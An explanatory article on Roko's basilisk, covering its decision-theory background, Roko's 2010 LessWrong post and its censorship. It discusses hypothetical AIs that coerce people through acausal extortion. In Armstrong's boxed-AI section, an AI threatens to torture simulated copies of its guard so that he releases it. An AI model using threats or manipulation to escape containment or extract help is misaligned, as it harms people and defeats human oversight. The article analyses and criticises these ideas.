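# Roko's basilisk: the idea that a future AI will punish those who did not help create it, and why it is given low priority

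## The ideas the argument was built from

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. In the scenario, this AI has good aims, and it punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did not help create it. Anyone who foresees the punishment has a reason to help now, which is why such an AI might threaten it. A user with the pseudonym Roko posted the argument on the internet forum LessWrong in July 2010, after the forum's readers had spent more than a year discussing some unusual ideas about rational choice. The argument depends heavily on those ideas, because the AI does not exist yet, cannot send a message into the past, and could only punish people after their chance to help had gone.

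### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, was largely responsible for creating the forum and the small institute behind it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the institute's founding to July 2000. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gives its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then leave human intelligence far behind. On the forum, a "positive singularity" meant an intelligence explosion that turns out well for humanity.

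According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, the site grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had written since November 2006. LessWrong began in February 2009 as a community blog built from Yudkowsky's posts, with Reddit-style threads and more contributors than Overcoming Bias.

The institute depended on donations. An outsider's review of its tax filings, *SIAI* (2011), found that three people gave $323,000 in 2007. In a December appeal, MIRI (2009) offered donors "greater odds of a positive Singularity and lesser odds of human extinction". The following June, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) reported that people had asked the charity evaluator several times what a donation to the institute was worth. In 2010, people in these circles were therefore considering how much money they owed the cause, and Roko's post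 singles out donors.

The institute wanted the first superintelligence to be a "Friendly AI", one that people could trust to promote good ends on its own. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should work out what those ends are from humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In the paper's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so giving him the box he asked for would not get him what he wants. A CEV-guided AI would make the same kind of correction for all of humanity, on far harder questions, and would act where many people's corrected wishes strongly agree.

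Yudkowsky's CEV proposal included no list of rights. When a correspondent objected that a majority might then coerce a few individuals, he answered that programmers who fixed such rights in advance would be taking over the world, and that the most they could do was appoint a "Last Judge" to inspect the predicted outcome and refuse it if necessary. The design therefore did not flatly prohibit harming some people for the sake of others, and a reader could wonder what a CEV-guided AI might do to those who had failed to help it. Yudkowsky considered such speculation a distraction. On SL4, the mailing list where many of these discussions took place, participants had to donate to the institute before speculating about what CEV would do. A $10 donation allowed 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 allowed unlimited argument until the singularity.

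The threat of punishment also assumes that nobody can stop the AI from carrying it out. In *What is a Singleton?*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) had named this kind of unchallenged control. He defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine with no rival strong enough to thwart it. Roko used the word in his post to mean the AI.

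### Newcomb's problem

The argument draws partly on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Rival decision theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player is offered two boxes and may take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor studied the player beforehand. If it expected the player to take only box B, it put the million in, and if it expected the player to take both, it left box B empty. Nothing can now change the contents. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives the predictor a perfect record over a thousand games, but a success rate of 99% is enough for the puzzle.

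Players who take only box B get $1,000,000 in 99 of every 100 cases, so they average $990,000. Players who take both boxes get $1,000 in 99 of every 100 cases and $1,001,000 in the other, so they average $11,000.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT), the rule that one should choose the act with the best causal effects, still takes both boxes. Let *p* be the probability that box B already holds the million. Taking box B alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The choice cannot change *p*, because the predictor acted earlier, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. Causal theorists agree that people who take one box end up richer, but say the predictor has chosen to pay people for being irrational, just as it might have chosen to pay them for believing that the sky is green.

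Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) as an alternative. The predictor is right so often presumably because it has a good model of the player, which means that some version of the player's reasoning took place when it made its forecast. The decision is then the output of a single computation that runs twice, once in the forecast and once in the player's head, so settling the output settles it in both places. If the output is "take only box B", the predictor very probably foresaw that and filled the box. A TDT player therefore compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes only box B. With these sums, taking one box has the higher average payoff as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

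Evidential decision theory, an older rival of CDT, also leads to taking one box. Its rule is to choose whichever act would be the best news. Yudkowsky distinguishes it from TDT with a medical example, in which a gene makes people fond of chewing gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, against which gum offers some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers die. Chewing helps either way, but learning that one is about to chew is bad news because it suggests that one has the gene, so someone following evidential decision theory abstains. A TDT agent chews, as a CDT agent does, because the gene contains no copy of the chewer's reasoning. TDT departs from ordinary causal reasoning only when two decisions come from the same computation. That restriction matters a good deal for the basilisk,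 where the two parties are a present-day human and a machine that nobody has built.

The cryptographer Wei Dai developed another theory, updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent follows the policy, a complete plan of what to do in each situation, that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take one box. UDT and TDT agents choose differently in the following case. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $1,000,000 to anyone it predicts would have handed over $5 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $5. A TDT agent reasons from the known result of the toss, which rules out the million, and keeps the $5. A UDT agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying was worth half of $1,000,000 minus half of $5, or $499,997.50. It accepts a sure loss in its actual situation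 for the sake of what its policy earns in others. The basilisk's AI would have to do something very similar when it spends resources on punishing people whose choices it can no longer change.

### Precommitment

A causal reasoner can also win the million by precommitting, which means binding oneself in advance to an action that one may have no reason to take when the time comes. If players could bind themselves to take only box B before the predictor looks at them, this would cause the predictor to fill it. Yudkowsky points out that binding themselves would be rational under every decision theory.

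Yudkowsky takes a small game with the same structure from the philosopher Edward McClennen; the moves have plainer labels here. Row moves first and either trusts Column or guards against Column. Column then either honours the trust or exploits the position. If Row trusts and Column honours, Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. If Row trusts and Column exploits, Row gets 1 and Column gets 4. If Row guards, Row gets 3 and Column gets 1 when Column honours, and both get 2 when Column exploits. Column does better by exploiting whatever Row has done. Row expects this and guards, so both get 2. If Column could make a binding promise to honour, Row would trust, and Column would get 3. Column therefore gains by giving up the option to exploit, even though exploiting would always have the higher payoff at the moment of choice.

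Precommitment supports threats as well as promises. Bostrom (2009) observes in *Information Hazards* that a threat is meant to deter, and that carrying it out afterwards often leaves the threatener worse off, so a threat works only if it is credible. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer swerve reliably at the last moment, so a rational opponent gives way.

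Ordinary precommitment has to happen before the other side decides, so an AI that does not yet exist cannot visibly commit itself to a threat against people today. But an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) acts as it would have wanted to bind itself to act, without having to bind itself first. If the future AI reasons this way, and people today can work out that it will, it might seem to be in the same position as an agent that made its threat in advance.

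### From a prisoner's dilemma with a copy to acausal trade

Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, both players in the prisoner's dilemma have a stake in the outcome. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without communicating with the other. The article on the basilisk on the Alignment Forum, a research site closely linked to LessWrong, uses the following payoffs in dollars, with the player's own listed first.

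| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| **Player defects** | 15, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the other player is an exact copy, a second run of the same program with the same inputs. A CDT agent reasons that if the copy cooperates, defecting pays $15 instead of $10, and if the copy defects, defecting pays $1 instead of $0. It therefore defects, the copy does the same, and each gets $1. A TDT agent recognizes that both will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each, and it cooperates.

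The copy need not be perfect. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability *q*. By this reasoning, cooperating is worth 10*q* on average and defecting is worth *q* + 15(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when *q* exceeds 0.625. The comparison depends on how likely the two decisions are to match, and the distance between the players doesn't affect that.

Acausal trade extends this from copies to strangers. It is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of the other. Imagine one AI that wants to protect living things and another, too far away to contact, that wants to make paperclips. Each can work out how the other thinks. The first predicts that the second would spare an inhabited planet if it could expect some paperclips in return. The second predicts that the first would turn a lifeless star into paperclips if it could expect the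 planet to survive. If each is disposed to keep its side of the bargain exactly when it predicts that the other will, both do so and both gain. The predictions must be accurate. According to the Alignment Forum, TDT players can rely on mutual cooperation only if both run TDT and this is common knowledge between them, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

The partners may also live at different times. A person today might do something for an agent in the far future because they predict that it will repay them. This works only if the agent is the sort that repays people who correctly predicted that it would. A threat can replace the reward, which results in acausal extortion, a threat between agents who cannot communicate that works only if the target predicts it and gives in.

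### Simulated copies and the dead

A superintelligence might arrive long after the people it wished to punish had died. The usual answer is that the AI would reconstruct the dead person in software, in enough detail that the simulation thinks and feels, and punish the simulation. For this to frighten a self-interested person, a running program must be able to suffer, and the simulation must be that same person rather than someone similar.

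The case for the second claim usually begins with the fact that the body's atoms are replaced over the years, yet nobody concludes that the person has been replaced. On this view, what persists is a pattern of memory, character and habits of thought, and a faithful simulation continues that pattern as well as the old body would have. Critics object that the pattern can be duplicated. If the AI runs two simulations of the same dead woman and treats them differently, each has an equal claim to be her, yet they are clearly two people, and it is hard to see how both could be the one who died. People who think survival requires a living body, or an unbroken stream of experience, add that a billion tortured copies would be a billion other victims, and that the original would feel nothing.

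Anyone who rejects the identity claim can regard the threat to punish the dead as a threat to harm strangers who resemble the dead. An altruist may still care about those strangers, but the threat no longer puts the altruist in danger. People still alive when the AI arrives remain exposed, since the AI can punish them without simulating anyone.

A related argument assumes only that simulations can be conscious, and makes no assumption about personal identity. Suppose the AI runs a million simulations of someone's life before the AI existed, each including the decision whether to help. The original and the copies all have the same experiences, so a person making that decision cannot tell which one they are. By simple counting, they have one chance in 1,000,001 of being the original. They therefore fear being punished in their present body, because it may already be simulated.

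In 2004, Yudkowsky addressed the worry that an AI might be unable to predict people without simulating them in such detail that the simulations became people. He replied that quantum effects make a perfect simulation of a living person impossible with any amount of computing power, and that rough prediction does not require one, just as people predict their friends without creating new minds in their heads. An AI could therefore predict someone well enough for many purposes and still be far from able to bring that person back.

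### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Even a reader who doubts every step so far may feel that the punishment is too terrible to ignore. Blaise Pascal made a similar argument about reward in the *Pensées* (1670). If God exists, he argued, belief brings an infinite reward, while what the believer gives up in this life is finite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so Pascal concluded that one should wager on God however unlikely God's existence seems. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a finite version on Overcoming Bias under the name Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our world to simulate and kill a number of people far too large to write out in digits. Suppose the victim gives this a chance of one in a quadrillion. A threat to a thousand quadrillion people still amounts to a thousand expected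 deaths, and if the victim lowers the probability, the stranger can name a larger number. Bostrom turned the case into a short philosophical dialogue in 2009, in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Roko's basilisk likewise sets a modest demand now against an improbable and enormous penalty later.

### Basilisks and information hazards

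The basilisk of legend is a reptile that kills with a glance. In the modern sense, a basilisk is information that damages the mind. This sense comes from science fiction, above all from "BLIT", a story that the British writer David Langford published in the magazine *Interzone* in 1988. Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Basilisks* lists dozens of tales about such information. Langford told Lightspeed that the idea came from wondering about images that "the human optical software can't process". In the story, computer researchers have discovered patterns that crash the brain of anyone who looks at them. A terrorist, Robbo, stencils one of these patterns on walls while wearing goggles that scramble his view of it. After his arrest, he dies in a cell when his memory pieces the pattern together from the scrambled fragments he saw.

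On LessWrong, "basilisk" came to mean any information that harms or endangers the people who hear it. Unlike Langford's patterns, which harm people directly, Roko's argument would be dangerous because of what another agent might do to those who had thought about it.

Bostrom had recently named this kind of danger an "information hazard", which he defines as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of the many types in his paper is the "knowing-too-much hazard", in which knowing something makes a person a target. The paper also discusses blackmail, in which the target becomes vulnerable only by learning of the threat. If Roko's argument worked, it would make its readers vulnerable in the same way. If the argument is unsound, any fear it causes is still real, but the argument is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense,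 because his definition covers only true information.

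## The post of July 2010 and its argument

Roko's argument followed several earlier puzzles about threats and simulated minds. In the first, humans threaten the AI. In 2007 Rolf Nelson, a contributor to the SL4 mailing list, asked how people alive then could restrain a hostile superintelligence that someone might build by accident decades later.

### Nelson's promise to a rogue AI

Nelson imagined that in 2040 somebody would build either a Friendly AI or, by mistake, a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out a certain number to 400 decimal places. The rogue is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone. Nelson proposed making a loud public promise in 2007. If the Friendly AI comes first, the person who made the promise will ask it in about 2050 to create a copy of the rogue that might have existed, with the beliefs and observations the rogue would have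 had just before its attack. If the copy tries to destroy humanity, the person will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it spares humanity and calculates in some harmless way, the person will let it finish. A real rogue in 2040 would have read the promise on the internet and could not tell whether it was real or the copy.

Nelson's 2007 blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* compares this with a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. In the paper, Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him in identical surroundings and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga would not have surrendered.

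Nelson also worked out how much doubt the rogue would need before it spared people. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for taking over the world with no regard for people, and 0.999 for taking over but leaving people reasonable freedom. Let *s* be the probability that it is in the simulation, where an attack earns nothing. Attacking is then worth 1 − *s* on average, and sparing people is worth 0.999 either way, so the rogue should spare them once *s* exceeds 0.001. The threshold is low because the two rewards differ by only 0.001.

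Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but might be worth trying, given the stakes. The rogue AI might destroy the world before it wondered whether the world was real, or its makers might have programmed it to assume the world was real. It might also aim never to let rewards or punishments manipulate it. A LessWrong commenter later added that the rogue could alter itself, before it looked at the outside world, so that it could not understand such threats. Anyone simulating it would then find threats useless. Another commenter answered that this would not protect the rogue from people who meant to carry out the threat regardless. *Message to Any Future AI*, a later paper that takes up Nelson's idea, addresses the AI and argues that it is probably in a simulation designed to test its benevolence.

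### Armstrong's AI in a box

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an unsympathetic article on a sceptics' wiki, lists two LessWrong posts by the mathematician Stuart Armstrong among the background to Roko's post. In one of them, "The AI in a box boxes you", from February 2010, a man called Dave guards an AI that can communicate only through a text terminal. After failing to talk him into releasing it, the AI threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each one for a thousand subjective years. The copies will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes earlier, and only those who refuse to let the AI out will be tortured. The AI then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

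Dave might release the AI out of pity for the copies, or out of fear that he is one himself, since there would be so many of them.

Dave could press the reset button to stop the AI before it hurt anyone, but Wei Dai pointed out that the AI could say it had already simulated his decision and had tortured or spared the copies accordingly. Wei Dai also worried that a Friendly AI would be easier to extort than one whose only goal was making paperclips, because a Friendly AI would care what happened to simulated people. Yudkowsky thought it was obviously right to ignore all blackmail and accept trades that benefit both sides, but he could not yet derive that policy from TDT or UDT. Another commenter remembered a whiteboard at "the house" that read "The Singularity Institute does NOT negotiate with counterfactual terrorists".

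The line between blackmail and trade was not obvious. If an AI tortures people to extract a concession, its offer to stop is blackmail, but if it was already torturing them because it enjoyed it, the same offer is a trade that leaves both sides better off. One commenter observed that an AI might have made itself enjoy torture long ago to improve its bargaining position. Some also doubted that vowing to ignore threats would settle the matter, since a blackmailer could vow in return to threaten people whatever the predicted result. Others objected that the blackmailer's vow would be self-defeating, because threatening people who never give in gains it nothing.

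Dave's AI exists, can talk to him, and gets out if he gives in. Roko's AI would have none of these advantages.

### The baron and the countess

The second post, Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), appeared in March. It gives his understanding of a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at an institute workshop, and RationalWiki credits it with introducing the concept of acausal blackmail. In its example, a baron and a countess have had an affair, and the baron threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. Revealing the affair costs each of them 100 points, and paying moves 10 points from her to him. The baron has four possible tactics, each a rule for responding to what she does.

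| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her better choice | Result (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | He reveals | He keeps silent | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | He reveals | He reveals | Refuse | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | He keeps silent | He keeps silent | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | He keeps silent | He reveals | Pay | 10, −10 |

The baron works out how the countess would respond to each tactic if she knew he had adopted it. Only blackmail earns him anything, so he chooses it, and she pays 10 to avoid losing 100. He never has to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter how much that would hurt him. Even if he also threatened to burn down his palace and boil himself in tar, she would still pay as long as she believed him.

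For two AIs to end up in this position, each must have the other's source code, and the countess must treat the baron's tactic as fixed while he treats hers as dependent on his. Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage", which the predictor in Newcomb's problem also has over the player. Two agents cannot have it over each other, but a third party, such as the countess's brother, could have it over the baron and threaten to shoot him if he blackmails her.

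The commenters immediately asked why the countess could not have committed in advance to never paying. One answered that whoever precommits first wins. Another replied that an agent's source code already determines what it will do, so neither side is "first". This difficulty is sharper for the basilisk, because the human lives and chooses before the AI exists. If the order of commitments matters, the human seems to have the advantage.

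### The altruist's burden

Roko was a prolific and respected contributor to LessWrong, and an intern at the institute, when he posted *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010) on 22 July. The post is about how other people treat donors, and it contains no punishing AI. He argues that markets pay people for being useful to strangers, but that charity has no such mechanism. Someone who gives a great deal to a very efficient charity helps billions of people, each by a tiny amount that they do not notice. This comes at the expense of a few people close to the donor, such as friends, partners and children, who do notice and retaliate.

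Roko's evidence was mostly personal. He reported that someone vitally important in the movement to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, had a partner who pressed them to do less, and that his own family and friends had made him feel weird. He wrote that people feel as if they are in a cult when they believe that the world is in grave danger and that only a select group understands this. He also cited research on status and romance, but conceded that each study provided only a little evidence. He thought an ideal altruist in a rich country would give away roughly 99.5% of their disposable income, and he knew of nobody who did.

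Several commenters rejected the diagnosis. One said that partners resent any time and money spent elsewhere, not only on charity. Another questioned whether the institute needed donations, since Yudkowsky could have published his ideas online while working a day job. Yudkowsky replied that he could not do justice to two jobs. The next day's argument depended on his being right about this, because an AI has no reason to frighten people into making donations that would not speed its creation.

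### The singleton and the lottery ticket

On 23 July Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Yudkowsky deleted it within hours, but RationalWiki preserves the central passage. Roko raises the "ominous possibility" that, if the singularity goes well, the resulting singleton may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks and did not give 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. The threat would encourage people to give more and make a good outcome more likely. Roko had in mind the AI that the institute hoped to build, which would follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

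Roko wrote that people who currently ignore existential risk might wake up in "a world of fun and plenty", while a significant fraction of those working to reduce it, "say, the least generous half", might find themselves in a living hell. A donor who gave a third of their income would then be worse off than a neighbour who had never heard of existential risk. The donor's family would resent the size of the donations, and the AI would still punish the donor for not giving more.

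Roko wrote that a donor who took the possibility of punishment into account and gave more would be an even likelier target. A threat is useful only against people who respond to it, and someone who changes their behaviour because of an imagined punishment has shown that they do. He admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called the injustice "oh-so-very utilitarian".

Roko's proposed way to escape punishment relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which everything that quantum physics allows happens in some branch of reality. A donor would firmly commit to giving any lottery winnings to the cause, then buy a ticket. In some branch the ticket would win and the donor would give the money, and Roko proposed that this would fulfil the donor's side of the bargain. The scheme also involved acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches. Roko answered "sure"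 when a commenter asked whether he was really doing all this.

It is hard to see why the AI would accept a lottery ticket in place of a donation. A $1 ticket with one chance in 100 million of winning $50 million would raise 50 cents for the cause on average, so an AI that wanted the largest total would prefer that the donor give the dollar directly. The trick works only if the AI treats a donor who keeps the bargain in a hundred-millionth of the branches as having kept it in all of them, and an AI that wanted to encourage donations would have little reason to do that.

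### The premises

Roko did not set out his reasoning step by step. Put in order, it needs at least the following premises.

| | Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every day without a benevolent superintelligence, people die whom it would have saved. | Empirical |
| 2 | A benevolent AI would therefore want to have existed sooner. | Moral |
| 3 | If donors expected punishment for giving too little, they would give more, and the AI would arrive sooner or more probably. | Empirical |
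| 4 | The AI may harm some people in order to save more. | Moral |
| 5 | The AI can keep to a policy of punishment as if it had precommitted, even when punishing no longer brings it any benefit. | Decision theory |
| 6 | People who foresee this policy can respond to it before the AI exists. | Decision theory, and partly empirical |
| | So the AI punishes those who foresaw it and gave too little. | Conclusion |

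Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) counts at least four premises in the argument that are nearly unique to the LessWrong community, which helps explain why outsiders find it absurd.

According to RationalWiki, Roko's case for urgency, which supports the first premise, was that more than 150,000 people die every day. If the AI could prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would result in about 55 million more deaths. This assumes the AI could cure even old age, but an AI that could prevent only a tenth of them would still have a strong reason to want to be built early.

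The third premise is that the threat would frighten people and that frightened people would donate. Roko reported that one person at the institute had been worried enough by the idea to have terrible nightmares. This shows that the threat can frighten someone, but not that fear leads people to donate. Frightened people might just as well turn against the project.

Simple arithmetic can make the fourth premise look reasonable, but only if the punishment is mild enough. Suppose the threat makes the AI arrive one day earlier, which saves 150,000 lives, and the AI punishes the 1,000 people who defied it. If each of them suffers for millions of years, the total harm may easily exceed the harm of the deaths prevented. The more frightening versions of the story therefore have a weaker utilitarian case.

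A CEV-guided AI would also have no instruction to maximise total utility. It would follow humanity's considered wishes, so Roko would need to show that those wishes include torturing people for giving away only some of their money. This seems unlikely, and calling the punishment utilitarian is not evidence for it.

### Alice and Bob

Premises 5 and 6 are easier to judge in a simplified case with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob, and each knows the other's source code. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes otherwise. Alice can read this in his code before he exists.

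In an example with invented numbers, Alice loses 10 points and Bob gains 10 if she leaves the money. If she leaves nothing, Bob punishes her, and she loses 100 points while he loses 1. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist, she leaves the money, because she would rather lose 10 points than 100. If she gives his existence a probability of *p*, she loses 100*p* points on average by refusing, so leaving the money is better only when *p* exceeds 0.1.

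If Bob follows causal decision theory (CDT), he does not punish Alice. When his turn comes, the money is either there or not, and he would lose a point and gain nothing by punishing her. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. If Bob follows TDT or UDT, he reasons that Alice has in effect been running a copy of his program in her head. The program's output then determines both what he does and what she predicted he would do, as in Newcomb's problem. Only a program that punishes can collect 10 points, and only if Alice gives in to threats. Roko thought that a superintelligence would be in the same position toward his readers as the Bob who follows TDT or UDT is toward Alice.

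The comparison assumes that Alice can read Bob's code and that she is the sort of agent who gives in to threats. People today have no such code to read, which leaves open whether the threat could be credible to them. Roko answered that the danger falls mainly on people who have thought about the argument, because they can better model the AI in their minds. Someone who has never imagined the AI cannot respond to its threat, so punishing them would achieve nothing.

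A donor also differs from Alice because giving in to the AI's threat helps to create the AI that makes it, while Alice's money has no effect on whether Bob will exist.

### What Roko concluded

Roko himself concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. In the comments, according to RationalWiki, he gave the scenario as a reason to replace CEV in the plans for Friendly AI with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". One commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than donations. Roko agreed, and said he was on the mob's side. The objection weakens his third premise, because a threat that turns people against the project delays the AI. He evidently cared less about this weakness than about the design flaw he thought he had found.

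Roko wanted a superintelligence that would not punish the people who had tried to help, and he was addressing readers who could still influence its design.

In the version most people know, the demand has changed from giving money to reduce existential risk to helping build the AI. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) quotes this version from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, in which the basilisk offers not to torture a copy of you "if you work to bring me about as fast as possible". Felton's *Roko's Basilisk* (2025) accurately quotes Roko's sentence about donors and existential risk, but then adds that the AI may punish anyone who knew of it and failed to do what they could to bring it into existence. The two demands were close on LessWrong in 2010, because many readers thought a Friendly AI was the best protection against every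 other catastrophe, but they are entirely different to a reader who doesn't share that belief.

Both versions start from the claim that if people build this AI, it will punish those who did not help. In the popular version, someone is bound to build it, so you had better help. Roko argued that such punishment would be intolerable, so people should build something else. His version leaves open whether the AI will be built, but the popular one works only if the AI is more or less inevitable, since nobody has to appease an AI that people can decide not to create.

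The popular reading has some basis in the post. A single donor cannot decide what everyone else builds, and may be tempted to comply in case the others go ahead. Roko's lottery ticket offered such a donor a cheap way to appease the AI. In the comments, he urged the institute to change the design so that nobody would need to appease it.

Later retellings have also mixed in Armstrong's boxed AI. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* includes the possibility that we already live in a simulation where the AI is rewarding or punishing us. RationalWiki notes that Roko did not use this argument. In his post, the AI simulates people to predict their behavior, then punishes the simulations to influence the real donors of 2010, who are deciding how much of their income to give away.

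## Deletion, ban and spread, 2010 to 2018

Shortly after Roko posted his argument, Yudkowsky replied in a comment written partly in capital letters, which the Alignment Forum article reproduces at length. "Listen to me very closely, you idiot," he wrote. He told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to follow through. He also repeated his view, familiar from the discussion of Armstrong's boxed AI, that one should ignore blackmail.

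Yudkowsky said he removed the post because it could cause horrible nightmares and could give distant superintelligences a motive to punish people who had thought about them closely enough. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew the necessary detail, and he was not sure that he did. Readers could easily overlook that doubt, because he also wrote in the same comment that one must be very clever to have "a genuinely dangerous thought". He said he was using capitals because Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do extremely evil things.

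According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and all the discussion under it within four hours. In the notice he left, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He banned all further comments on the topic and signed off with "KILLTHREAD", an old command from the SL4 mailing list.

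Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. He came back briefly in December 2010, under the name Formallyknownasroko, to say he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". He even regretted following the link that first got him thinking about transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome the limits of human biology. He thought a moment's carelessness with such ideas could do a person enormous harm, and put the probability of that harm at "1/500 type numbers".

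Roko did not explain where his figure of one in 500 came from. It is far larger than the one-in-a-quadrillion odds of Pascal's mugging, and anyone who believed it would have an ordinary reason to be afraid, since most people would avoid a holiday that carried a one-in-500 chance of death. Roko's fear therefore came from a danger he thought was fairly likely, as dangers go, and not from multiplying a negligible probability by an astronomical harm.

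In the same December discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that he had "botched" the attempted censorship. He thought he should have said nothing in public and instead privately messaged Roko to ask him to take the post down. Roko replied that he would have done so. The two men agreed on this less than five months after the deletion, but the ban lasted almost five more years.

### A threat against the moderator

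One LessWrong user tried to end the censorship with a threat. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (2010), waitingforgodel explained that seven weeks earlier they had precommitted to increase existential risk by 0.0001% each time a moderator censored a post or comment. Yudkowsky had now censored a post, and waitingforgodel had carried out the threat 20 minutes later. For each deletion, the user would send an email promoting a proposed law that conservatives might find attractive and that would, in the user's opinion, make an unfriendly AI more likely to come first.

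A 0.0001% increase in the risk of human extinction is one chance in a million. Commenters multiplied it by the number of people then alive and got about 6,790 expected deaths for one deleted post, not counting the future generations that extinction would prevent. Another commenter doubted that anyone could raise the risk that much by writing to a blogger.

The user denied that this was blackmail and compared it to a fine for driving without a seat belt. The user argued that a standing rule attaching a penalty to an action is a law, and that Yudkowsky's rule that he would delete dangerous posts was another. Readers of Armstrong's post about the boxed AI had already tried to distinguish blackmail from ordinary bargaining, without settling the question.

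Yudkowsky ignored the threat, as his policy on blackmail required, and the deletions continued. By their own account, waitingforgodel carried out the threat even though it had gained them nothing.

The replies to the post are some of the best surviving evidence of what forum members thought. One wrote that Roko's idea was the only thing they wished they didn't know. Another had found it "just really silly" and believed this reaction was common. A third had never read it and was glad it was gone, partly because they considered Yudkowsky the better decision theorist. Several people decided not to look for it because of such comments.

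One reply suggests that the ban itself frightened people. The commenter had not taken the post seriously when it first appeared, but became distressed after learning that Yudkowsky had censored it and concluding that others on the forum must think it was dangerous. They also attributed much of their distress to isolation and existing anxiety. Another commenter considered the threat extremely unlikely, then raised their estimate after someone better informed mentioned subtler versions of it. Both were reacting to how seriously other people treated the basilisk, and neither reported hearing a better argument for it.

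### RationalWiki becomes the main source

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage about the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that the forum had to censor it, and that becomes more likely to come true when people know about it, then added, "Yes they really do believe that." According to the Alignment Forum article, the editor had inferred what everyone else on the forum thought from Yudkowsky's angry comment.

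At first, people mostly called the argument "the Forbidden Post". A commenter on the original thread had noticed its resemblance to the deadly image in Langford's "BLIT", and in February 2011 a user called cousin_it used the phrase "Roko's basilisk". Google searches for the phrase increased only in late 2012.

By then RationalWiki's passage was growing into a separate article, and LessWrong's members could not answer it on their own site. Moderators occasionally deleted comments in old threads, leaving pages filled with the words "comment deleted". RationalWiki's editors report that the deleted discussions were generally full of counterarguments, as the comments on Roko's post had been, so frightened readers who went back to LessWrong for reassurance found very little. Some emailed RationalWiki's editors, who made fun of LessWrong but were almost the only people discussing the subject openly.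 The editors say they created the separate article for this reason, and they included a section of arguments and advice for worried readers.

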